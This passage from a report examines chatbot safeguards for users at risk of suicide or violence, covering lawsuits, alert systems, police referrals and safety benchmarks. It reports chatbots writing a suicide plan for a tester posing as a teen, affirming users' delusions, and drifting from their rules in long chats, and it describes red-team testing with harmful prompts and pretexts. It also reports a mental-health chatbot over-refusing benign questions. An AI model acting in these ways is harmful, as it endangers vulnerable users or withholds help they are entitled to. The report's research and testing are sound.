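Linking accounts also turns on safety notifications. When automated systems detect a serious self-harm concern in a teenager's messages, a small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. If they see signs of acute distress, the parent receives an alert by email, text message or push notification.

Trusted Contact, the version for adults, uses the same mix of software and reviewers, but the person named must first accept the role within a week. When the system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A review then follows, which OpenAI aims to finish in under an hour. The warning gives the user a chance to speak to the contact before the company does, but it may also delay help for someone in immediate danger.

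Human review helps because a person can see what an automated score leaves out. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time, since automated systems may pick up a signal without capturing intent. Anthropic relies less on staff. Under its protocol, the classifier triggers a banner, and a separate internal procedure covers concerns that arrive by other routes, such as reports from users or third parties.

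ChatGPT's parent alerts have done poorly in outside testing. Testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

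The system may wait for a history of worrying messages because this effectively cuts false alarms, since most people whom a classifier flags wrongly will not be flagged repeatedly. Reviewers may also have judged some of the test chats artificial. But if the system does need weeks of history, it will miss a teenager who opens an account during a crisis, and few parents would guess that from the feature's description.

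### Ending the conversation

Few developers make ending the chat a standard response to suicidal messages. Inflection AI comes closest. Its *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* commits the chatbot Pi to interrupting conversations that could encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT should not quit a conversation about mental health, although the app suggests breaks during long sessions.

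The Raines argue that OpenAI could have ended their son's conversations, because ChatGPT already stops users who ask for copyrighted text. But ChatGPT only refuses to supply the text, and the user can keep typing. The example shows only that OpenAI could block a dangerous reply while leaving the conversation open, which it should do for information about self-harm methods.

Closing the chat on a single flag would shut out seven people who are not at serious risk for every one who is, and the person at risk could open a new chat a moment later. Ending the chat makes more sense late in a long exchange, when the model's replies have started to go wrong and a fresh start might be safer than another message. Even then, the chatbot should give the person a way to reach someone.

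### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

OpenAI admitted on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows longer. It gave the example of a chatbot that correctly points to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, after many messages, gives an answer that breaks its rules.

Heavy use raises the risk of a dangerous reply even if the safeguards don't degrade. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply, at random, in one of every 1,000 messages to a person in crisis. The Raines allege that Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day, of which about 325 would be ChatGPT's. At that rate, the chance of at least one dangerous reply would be about 28% in a day and 90% in a week. A failure rate that looks excellent in a short test is far too high for someone who talks to the product for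 hours every day.

The model's behaviour also changes as the conversation grows, most likely because of the *long context* itself. A language model produces each reply by continuing all the text before it. That text is mostly the developer's instructions at first, but after several hundred messages it is mostly the conversation, including the model's own earlier replies. Anthropic has found that a model treats the earlier dialogue as its own and tends to stay consistent with it, which makes changing direction harder, so one poor reply makes another more likely. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately only 36% of the time when the company had it take over real conversations about mental-health struggles and self-harm partway through.

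*Agreement with the user* makes the drift worse. The Raines' complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". Someone in despair says many things that a good listener would gently question, and a model that tends to agree will accept a few more of them each day. It may also accept reassurance too easily. The Raines allege that when Adam played down injuries he had photographed, ChatGPT backed off instead of insisting on emergency help.

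*Stored memory* can carry the problem from one chat into the next. According to the Raines, ChatGPT's memory was on by default and collected their son's values, tastes and beliefs, which made its replies feel more personal. They also allege that it treated each new exchange as innocent, whatever he had said before. If both claims are true, ChatGPT used stored details to personalize its replies but not to make them more cautious. OpenAI's own account partly supports this, since in August 2025 the company was still researching how to make a disclosure in one chat affect ChatGPT's responses in another.

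OpenAI has not said how much each of these contributes, but it has since worked on all of them. It trained later versions of GPT-5 to stay more reliable in long conversations and reported over 95% reliability on a difficult test of its own. In May 2026 it added safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a model trained for safety work (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. It can then answer a question that looks harmless on its own more carefully because of what the user wrote last week.

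OpenAI reports that the update improved safe responses about suicide and self-harm by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% across separate ones. It gives no starting rates, so how many failures remain is unknown. Raters scored the summaries 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, and an error in a summary could affect how ChatGPT responds to someone in several later conversations.

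Gemini's permanent hotline option is a more modest fix, but once the card has appeared, the option stays available even if the model responds badly hundreds of messages later.

### Detecting a risk and acting on it

Adam Raine's chats show that detection achieves little without an adequate response. His parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%, but that no flag ever stopped a conversation. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. His parents also say the system recognised injuries in photographs he uploaded but gave a self-harm score of 0% to his last image, which showed preparations for his death.

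The source of these counts isn't entirely clear. The family describes real-time monitoring, but *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes the same figures from the original complaint, filed before OpenAI would normally have had to hand over internal records. The family had Adam's saved chats, and OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so the lawyers may have run the chats through it themselves. In that case, the counts would show what OpenAI could have detected, which is still important, but not that anyone received a warning.

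The base-rate problem does not explain the lack of a response. One flag on an unknown account is weak evidence, but 20 a week on the same account, and rising, is much stronger. Some novelists and crisis volunteers would produce a similar pattern, which is a good reason for a person to review the account before anyone acts. Whether such review is practical depends on how many accounts reach that level, which OpenAI has not published.

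ChatGPT referred Adam to help at least 100 times, by OpenAI's count. Fortune (2025), summarising the lawsuit, reports that it often offered no crisis resources. Both can be true, since he used it heavily for seven months. When OpenAI listed its safeguards in August 2025, it described human review only for users who threatened others. So even if a classifier had detected every sign of risk in Adam's messages, there would apparently have been nobody to notify.

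That has changed, at least for some families. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers did receive alerts on accounts like his, with months of worsening messages. But his parents would have had to link their accounts to get such alerts, and they say they learned of the conversations only by searching his devices after he died.

### The objection from privacy

People confide in chatbots in large part because they fear what would follow from telling another person. Sophie Rottenberg confided in a chatbot but not in her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR. Scanning conversations puts that privacy in doubt, and an alert ends it. A user who learns that the app may contact someone could move to a product with no safeguards. Some teenagers are in distress partly because of the parent who would receive the alert. Given how often classifiers are wrong, some alerts will also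 expose people who were never in danger.

OpenAI answered part of this objection in *Introducing parental controls* (2025). It accepted that it would sometimes raise a false alarm, but thought it better to alert a parent than to stay silent. Reviewers check each case before a parent is alerted, and the alert leaves out the chat. In August 2025 the company was not reporting self-harm cases to the police, also to protect privacy.

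The strength of the privacy objection depends on what happens after the scan. The company's computers already process every message to answer it, so a classifier that only displays a banner reveals nothing new to anyone. Anthropic sends nothing from Claude to the helplines or to Koko, and using the resources has no consequences for the user's account. The objection is much stronger against staff reading a conversation, safety notes that outlast the chat, and age checks that may ask an adult for identity documents. Persona deletes those documents within seven days, and OpenAI never receives them, but some people will reasonably prefer not to send them.

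Consent is the best available basis for sending alerts. Adults choose whether to have a trusted contact and who it should be. Teenagers have to accept the link with a parent, though a 14-year-old may not feel free to refuse. But someone determined to keep their thoughts secret is unlikely to sign up. Alerts sent without consent would reach more of these people, but might also drive away others who would have confided in the chatbot and been persuaded to call someone. Nobody can yet weigh the two effects properly, because OpenAI's descriptions of its alerts do not include how many it sends or how often the danger is real.

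## Responding when a user may harm someone else

A good reply can protect a suicidal user because the person in danger reads it. When a user may attack someone else, the person in danger is outside the conversation and usually doesn't know about it. The chatbot should still give a supportive reply, which may calm the user, but that reply can't warn the potential victim.

The three other steps are for the chatbot to refuse to help with an attack, for the company to suspend the account, and for its staff to tell the police. A user who is refused or suspended can carry on elsewhere, and after a suspension the company no longer sees what the user is planning. Only a police report reaches someone who can protect the victim, but it can also do the most damage if it is wrong. Asking for consent, as OpenAI does with trusted contacts, is little help because few people planning an attack would name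 a friend for the company to call.

### From a flagged conversation to a police report

Three of the four cases below concern OpenAI, which described its procedure in April 2026. Automated tools look for signs of violence in what users write and how they behave, and a trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or escalate the case. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI bans the user, may ban their other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. Staff investigate a limited number of cases more deeply, using structured criteria to assess the risk. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

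A company can therefore ban a user for breaking a rule, but it must predict that the user will harm someone before reporting them to police. Under this standard, some users will be dangerous enough to ban but not to report, as was the case with the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

The procedure also depends on reviewers having time to read what the software sends them. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, OpenAI's review team is very small and cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

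### What changed in 2026

The most important change is that OpenAI's reviewers can now refer a case even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained this in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, sixteen days after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI had been revising its protocol for several months, so at least part of the change seems to predate the shooting. But the looser standard affects old cases only if someone reopens them, and the letter mentions no review of accounts that OpenAI had already banned.

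DW reported that Canadian officials had summoned OpenAI's safety team and threatened regulation. The company promised to set up a direct contact for Canadian police, better detect banned users who return, and periodically check the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence.

On 30 October, OpenAI announced measures meant to work at an earlier stage. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the user's account if this happens repeatedly. ChatGPT will also give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, and teenagers less practical information about weapons. OpenAI expected to start introducing these changes within weeks.

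Ending the chat makes more sense when a user may harm someone else than when the user is suicidal, because the person at risk isn't relying on the reply. But some users are a danger to both themselves and others, and in three of the four cases below, the user died by suicide. If someone talks about killing both other people and themselves, ending the chat would conflict with OpenAI's October 2025 rules, which forbid the model from quitting a conversation about mental health. A reasonable compromise would be for the chatbot to stop discussing the violence but keep offering crisis help while a reviewer looks at the case.

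OpenAI also disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome. The total is roughly 15 a week from a product with more than a billion weekly users. Referrals are very rare, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it should make more. The company has promised a safety report in early 2027 but has not committed to publishing the number of bans or a breakdown of referrals by country.

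Police can also request user data from the company. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026. In the previous six months, OpenAI received 10 and disclosed data in response to one. These figures don't include the company's own referrals.

### Four cases

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and injured others. A wounded bystander alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT talked at length with the accused man about mass shootings, notoriety, the campus and suicide in the days and hours before the attack. The widow of one of the dead alleges that ChatGPT helped him plan it, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Florida's attorney general is conducting a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the shooting, according to OPB's *New lawsuits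 claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), but the existence of an investigation does not establish that the chats contributed to the attack.

Many people ask a chatbot about a past shooting or a university campus for ordinary reasons. If the bystander's account is right, the warning sign was the combination of subjects and how close together they came up, which a check on single messages would probably miss.

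On 5 August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. Soelberg had paranoid delusions and had posted many of his ChatGPT conversations online, so there is little doubt that he discussed the delusions with the chatbot. The dispute is over how its replies affected him. Adams's heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified his delusions and helped direct them at his mother (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*). A related federal suit, which OpenAI has failed to have dismissed or paused, alleges that ChatGPT told him she was spying on him and had tried to kill him (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

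On this account, Soelberg saw himself as the victim. A system scanning for threats against his mother might have found none, even as the danger to her grew. In a case like this, the chatbot's reply matters more than the threshold for contacting the police, because agreeing with the user that someone is an enemy can endanger that person, which kindness to the user can't prevent.

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, killed himself in early October 2025 after long conversations with Google's Gemini. His father alleges in a lawsuit that his son came to believe Gemini was his conscious "AI wife", trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. According to the suit, Gemini sent him there in late September to stage a "catastrophic accident" and destroy all records and witnesses. He allegedly went, armed with knives and wearing tactical gear, to intercept a truck that never appeared.

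Google responded that it designs Gemini not to encourage real-world violence, and that in this case the chatbot made clear it was an AI. Its statement mentions hotline referrals but not the police. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, has said it is unclear whether anyone at Google reviewed the most alarming conversations. If the allegations are true, Gemini itself proposed the violence, and referring the user to a crisis hotline would not have protected the truck's driver.

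On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two relatives at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed six people at a school, and herself. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports the victims' central claim, that OpenAI was negligent in not telling the police about her chats.

OpenAI has confirmed that its software flagged Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, and that human reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned her but did not refer her to the police, because it had not identified what O'Leary calls "credible and imminent planning". She used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. O'Leary also concedes in a letter that OpenAI would refer the June account to the police under its current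 protocol.

Other facts remain in dispute. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI employees had debated calling the police. British Columbia alleges in its own suit that company leaders rejected a staff recommendation to call them, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. The plaintiffs also claim that updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for the shooter to get violent content from ChatGPT. OpenAI accuses them of quoting selectively. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It also says her use fell by over 90% after she complained about the newer version.

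The refusals do more to defend the chatbot's behaviour than the company's. If the count is correct, the model repeatedly detected that something was wrong, but no one outside OpenAI heard about it. She was evidently still using ChatGPT in the autumn, months after the ban. It is much less certain that a report in June 2025 would have prevented an attack eight months later, since that depends on what the police would have found and done.

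### The therapist's duty and the chatbot company

American law does not generally require anyone to control another person's behaviour or warn the people it endangers. It makes an exception for some special relationships, and the best-known example comes from California. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later he killed her.

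In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an intended victim if they know, or by the standards of their profession should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. The court wrote of confidentiality that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins", so a therapist may have to warn the victim, tell the police or take other steps.

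The same court limited this duty in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). It found that the county had no duty to warn when it released a young offender who had threatened to kill some unnamed child in the neighbourhood, because there was no particular person to warn. California later passed a law under which therapists are liable for failing to protect others only if a patient has told them of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

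The main argument for extending the duty to a chatbot company is that the company may be the only one who knows about the danger. It has the user's words in writing, can cut off the service, and can call the police with little effort. OpenAI already has trained staff and outside experts to judge which users are dangerous, so it can hardly argue that the task is impossible.

The main argument against a duty to report threats is that using a chatbot isn't treatment. A therapist meets the patient, knows their history and can ask what they meant, while a reviewer sees text from a stranger who may be writing a novel or using a false name. With hundreds of millions of accounts and many false alarms, a company afraid of being sued for every missed threat would probably report far too many people. And if the duty arises only once somebody has read the chats, a company could avoid it by not reading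 them.

OpenAI made a version of this argument when it asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a lawsuit over the Florida State shooting. It argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI argued in motions of September 2026 that courts in British Columbia should hear the claims. In a later motion, it denied having the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. The unredacted text became public on 7 December, weeks after OpenAI filed it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

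As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the duty to warn in either set of cases. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley's 3 December order in the Tumbler Ridge litigation concerned secrecy. She refused to keep the attacker's chats sealed wholesale, and found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, applies to ChatGPT.

The comparison with a therapist is weak when software has only flagged a conversation, but much stronger once trained people have studied it and judged how dangerous the user is, as a therapist would. A narrow duty could begin at that stage, when reviewers conclude, or any competent reviewer would conclude, that a user seriously threatens an identifiable person. Legislators would probably also have to require some review, so that companies couldn't avoid the duty by not looking.

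A narrow duty might not help the Tumbler Ridge families, because much would depend on whether the June chats pointed to a particular person or school. It better fits a suit by a San Francisco woman, identified as Jane Doe, whose stalker used ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her claim that OpenAI deactivated his account after flagging him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. She alleges that employees restored it, and that OpenAI did nothing after she came forward as his target. If she is right, the company did not have to work out who was in danger.

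### How to test the response to a threat

Developers can test the chatbot's replies much as they test replies about suicide. Testers send a request or a whole conversation that suggests violence, then score whether the chatbot withholds practical help, avoids endorsing the plan and tries to calm the user. Because of cases like Soelberg's, the tests need to include delusions about other people as well as open threats. They also need to include harmless messages that resemble threats, such as crime fiction and angry complaints about an employer, to catch unnecessary refusals.

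People decide whether to call the police, and none of this tests their decisions. A company could do so by mixing invented cases with real ones to see which its reviewers refer to the police, or by having several reviewers judge the same case separately. It could also check how often a banned user can return unnoticed.

Much less testing seems to be public for violence toward others than for suicide. Researchers have published several benchmarks of how chatbots respond to suicidal users, and OpenAI has released clinicians' ratings of its models' replies. On violence, OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that evaluations and red teaming had helped it strengthen detection in long conversations, but it gave no scores. Its October announcement gave no error rates either.

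The closest thing to a published result is O'Leary's statement that the new protocol would report the June 2025 account to the police. This is useful, but it is only one case, and OpenAI already knew how it had ended. A protocol that reported every flagged user would also report this account. To judge the new threshold, outsiders would need to know how many other accounts from that month the protocol would have reported, and what became of those users.

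Even good records would leave some uncertainty. If the police visit someone and no attack follows, the visit may have worked or there may never have been a plan.

### False reports and missed threats

A missed threat can lead to many deaths, as it did in Tumbler Ridge. False reports usually do less harm, but there can be many more of them, and some do serious harm. Armed police may arrive at the home of someone who is confused or suicidal. Someone with psychosis may see the visit as proof of the plot they feared. The great majority of ChatGPT users who show signs of psychosis or mania will never attack anyone.

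People also confide violent thoughts they have no wish to act on. Many new parents, for example, have unwanted thoughts of harming their baby, which frighten them and very rarely lead to violence. A parent who thought a chatbot might report them would have good reason to keep quiet, and might never learn that such thoughts are common and treatable.

OpenAI linked to a Brazilian case to support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots. According to Rijo, the company passed information to the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI forwarded the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. The arrest alone doesn't establish whether the referral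 saved a child's life or led to the detention of an innocent man.

How the police respond to a report matters as much as how many reports are wrong. Suppose one in 50 of OpenAI's 200 referrals stopped a killing. The referrals would save four lives, but police would also investigate 196 people who would have killed no one. Most people would probably accept that if the 196 had a short visit from an officer trained in mental health, and far fewer would if each spent 54 days in custody. OpenAI can't control how the police respond, but it can tell them how confident it is and what it doesn't know.

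It can also send the whole conversation. The Brazilian man's lawyer complains that investigators received only his client's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could show whether the man was planning a crime, writing a story or following the chatbot's suggestions, as Gavalas's father alleges his son did with Gemini.

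## Testing replies to a single message or a short exchange

A chatbot's replies are the easiest part of its safeguards to test, because testers can collect thousands of replies without involving anyone at risk. In a single-turn test, they send one message and score one reply. The results depend heavily on which messages they choose and what they count as a good reply.

### How to build the test

The test messages should cover the full range of risk, from a passing wish to be dead to a plan for tonight, in the words real people use. Because the right reply depends on the level of risk, clinicians then rate each message, preferably without seeing one another's ratings. *Evaluating a Consumer LLM for Suicide Risk Response Calibration* (Keskin, Park and Bozkurt, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with 60 short case descriptions at graded levels of risk, including people in distress but not suicidal.

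The list also needs harmless messages that look dangerous. A student may want suicide statistics for an essay, or a widower may write about his wife's death. Without them, a chatbot that answered everything with a helpline number could get a perfect score. Testers should report results for the harmless messages separately, because a chatbot that misses people at risk can have the same average score as one that turns students away.

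Language models give different replies to the same message, so testers have to send each one many times. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to a certain message one time in 20. A single try will miss the problem 95% of the time, 20 tries will miss it 36% of the time, and 100 tries less than 1% of the time. Even a clean result leaves some doubt. If nothing goes wrong in 100 tries, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. (Statisticians call this the rule of three: when there are no failures, dividing three by the number of tries gives a rough upper limit at 95% confidence.)

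Sending the same message many times doesn't make up for testing only a few messages. Testers who collect a hundred replies to one question learn a lot about how the chatbot answers it, but very little about how it will respond when someone words the question differently.

In the last step, testers score each reply, either with a single label such as "harmful" or against a rubric, a written list of what a good reply must and must not do. The early tests used single labels.

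### McBain's 30 questions

Ryan McBain of RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, led one of the first tests to use questions rated by clinicians. His team wrote 30 questions about suicide. Psychiatrists and clinical psychologists rated each from 1 to 5 for the risk that someone would use the answer to attempt suicide, according to Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025). They rated a question about which US state has the highest suicide rate as very low risk, and questions about how to make sure an attempt succeeds as very high risk.

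In October 2024, the team sent each question 100 times to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro through developer cloud services rather than the consumer apps. 404 Media reports that this produced 9,000 replies, which the researchers sorted into direct and indirect answers.

None of the models answered a very-high-risk question directly, and GPT-4o mini and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. Between those extremes, the models' responses hardly varied with the level of risk. GPT-4o mini, for example, answered high-risk questions 78% of the time and low-risk questions 73% of the time. According to HealthDay, Claude's odds of answering directly were about twice GPT-4o mini's, and Gemini's were less than a tenth of GPT-4o mini's. Gemini did not answer even the question about states.

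Some direct answers, such as advice on helping a suicidal friend, are appropriate, as in Cantor and colleagues' later study. The results on the five high-risk questions are more worrying. Four ask which means of suicide are most often fatal, and both GPT-4o mini and Claude tended to answer such questions.

*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review, describes four studies with similar results. Chatbots matched clinical benchmarks reasonably well when the risk was very low or very high, but failed in between. Some errors were too cautious and others not cautious enough. In one of the studies, GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran it assessed, however urgent the case.

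### Posing as 13-year-olds

The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested GPT-4o in the summer of 2025. Its researchers posed as three invented children, one of them depressed and suicidal, and held a conversation of up to two hours as each, working from 20 prepared messages. ChatGPT wrote a suicide plan for the suicidal girl after 65 minutes and suicide notes after 72. Associated Press reporters reviewed more than three hours of the exchanges, according to PBS.

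The researchers then sent all 60 messages to the model through the API, 20 times each. They labelled a reply harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. By that definition, 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) were harmful, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025). The rate was lower for messages about suicide and self-harm (176 of 400 replies, or 44%) and higher for those about eating disorders (66%).

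Because the group was looking for failures, the 44% applies only to its own list of messages. The group's own researchers also assigned the labels. A second researcher checked them and a third helped settle disagreements, which protects against carelessness but less well against a point of view the researchers share. Still, a product for the public should never write a suicide note for a 13-year-old.

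In this test, the app gave a harmful reply to 45 of the 60 messages, while at least one of the API's 20 replies was harmful for 36. Cantor and colleagues later found, by contrast, that consumer websites were much less likely than APIs to answer the most dangerous questions. The Center's conversations in the app had built up context, and its researchers pressed on when ChatGPT refused, so the app's worse result may come more from the conversations than from the app itself.

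In a follow-up that October, the Center counted 63 harmful replies out of 120 from GPT-5 and 52 out of 120 from GPT-4o, Futurism reported. The group's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, called GPT-5 an "upgrade" that generates even more potential harm. The test was too small to support that claim, because a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about one time in six if the two models were equally likely to give a harmful reply. OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect an early-October update to GPT-5.

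### The rerun on newer models

In January 2026, *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) repeated both tests on GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. A later revision added DeepSeek V3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. The researchers tested every model through its API with no system prompt or outside safeguards, and an automated judge scored the replies. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the company helped to fund the research of a fifth. But they disclosed the connection and used other people's questions.

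On McBain's questions, the models answered directly this often:

| Risk as rated by clinicians | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (6 questions) | 0% | 13.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| High (5) | 33.6% | 78.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Medium (10) | 61.9% | 68.7% | 66.1% | 18.3% |
| Low (5) | 89.0% | 93.0% | 92.4% | 26.6% |
| Very low (4) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.3% |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 answered less often as the risk rose, unlike GPT-4o mini in 2024. GPT-5.1 mostly did the same, but it answered high-risk questions more often than medium-risk ones. Its 13.7% in the top row comes almost entirely from one question, which it answered in 81 of 100 tries, and it would have looked as safe as the others if McBain's team had left out that question.

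Ash has the lowest numbers, partly because it over-refuses. It told users which state has the highest suicide rate only 5% of the time, though a therapy app might reasonably ask why someone wants to know. It also directly answered a question about the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts in only 25% of tries, against 74% to 100% for the other models, which is harder to defend. But when a user disclosed suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Ash answered 93% of the time, more than any competitor. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that a low rate of direct answers could reflect indiscriminate avoidance.

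The second test ran 30 prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate 100 times each. On the ten about suicide and self-harm, GPT-5 gave a harmful reply 12% of the time, GPT-5.1 44% and GPT-5.2 29%. The three models added later ranged from 8% to 13%, and Ash's rate was 0.4%. Adding an innocent-sounding pretext raised the rate for most of the models, including Ash, so a careful test includes such variants and reports them separately. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both did worse here than the earlier GPT-5, which is a good reason to rerun a test at every release.

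The researchers also ran two other published tests, one of plainly unsafe requests and one in which the user keeps reframing a request over several messages. Every model passed nearly every time. Tests this easy can still show when a new model is much worse than the last, but they no longer show which of two good models is safer.

### What 20,000 real conversations added

The paper also includes an audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash, drawn at random from users who had agreed to share their data for research. Half were from September 2025 and half from December. Real users write in ways that test authors would struggle to invent. One had made up a private code of shapes and colours to refer to self-harm and to show how close they were to acting. Ash's classifier missed the later messages in this code, but the model interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources.

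An automated judge screened each conversation four times and flagged 800 that might involve suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Ash's classifier had already flagged 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the rest and confirmed 80 real cases that the classifier had missed. In 77 of them, the model itself had given crisis resources. In the other three, all about non-suicidal self-injury, the user got none in that conversation.

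Stamatis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or three in 800. But the 800 include conversations that the classifier caught and others that clinicians judged to be false alarms. Among confirmed cases that depended on the model alone, the failure rate was three in 80, or nearly 4%. In the audit, the classifier also missed at least 15% of the real cases among the flagged conversations, so Ash needed both layers.

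The automated judge could also have missed cases, so clinicians read another 600 conversations chosen at random, without knowing what the software had decided. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. By the rule of three, failures should occur in no more than about 0.5% of all conversations. That bound is low mainly because most conversations carry no risk. For people at risk, six successes out of six is statistically consistent with a true success rate as low as 54%.

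The audit measured whether Ash provided crisis resources, so it provides little evidence about the quality of the rest of the reply. Few developers have published anything comparable, and a company with more users could run a much larger audit.

### Scoring with a rubric

DistressBench, which the data and testing company Scale AI published in October 2026, measures what a reply offers as well as what it avoids. Of its 718 conversations, 299 contain one user message and the other 419 contain several, nearly always three. The conversations cover 23 subcategories, including suicidal ideation, planning, the aftermath of an attempt, self-injury, psychosis and grief. The user's messages are fixed in advance and the model under test writes every reply, but only its final reply counts toward the score.

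Each conversation has its own rubric of 6 to 20 yes-or-no criteria. A language model wrote the first drafts from a clinician's notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria, added 1,731 of their own and gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20 for its importance in that conversation. The score is the share of the total weight that the reply earns:

S = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

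Here w is a criterion's weight, and m is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A model's overall score is its average over all 718 conversations, each run three times.

Suppose a man writes that his family would be better off without him and that he has started putting his affairs in order. The chatbot replies, "I'm so sorry it has come to this. It sounds as if you're thinking about ending your life, and I'm glad you told me. Could you go and sit with your sister this evening?" An invented rubric might score the reply like this:

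| Criterion | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises that he may be suicidal | 9 | 9 |
| Responds with warmth | 7 | 7 |
| Suggests something that could ease the next few hours | 5 | 5 |
| Contains nothing dangerous | 6 | 6 |
| Doesn't lecture or shame him | 3 | 3 |
| Gives a crisis line | 20 | 0 |
| **Total** | **50** | **30** |

The reply is kind and harmless, but it scores 30 points (60%) because it leaves out the crisis line. A curt "I can't help with this. Call 988" would score 29 points for including the crisis line and avoiding danger and lecturing. Two very different replies can get almost the same total, so developers should also look at the separate scores for each kind of criterion.

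### What DistressBench found

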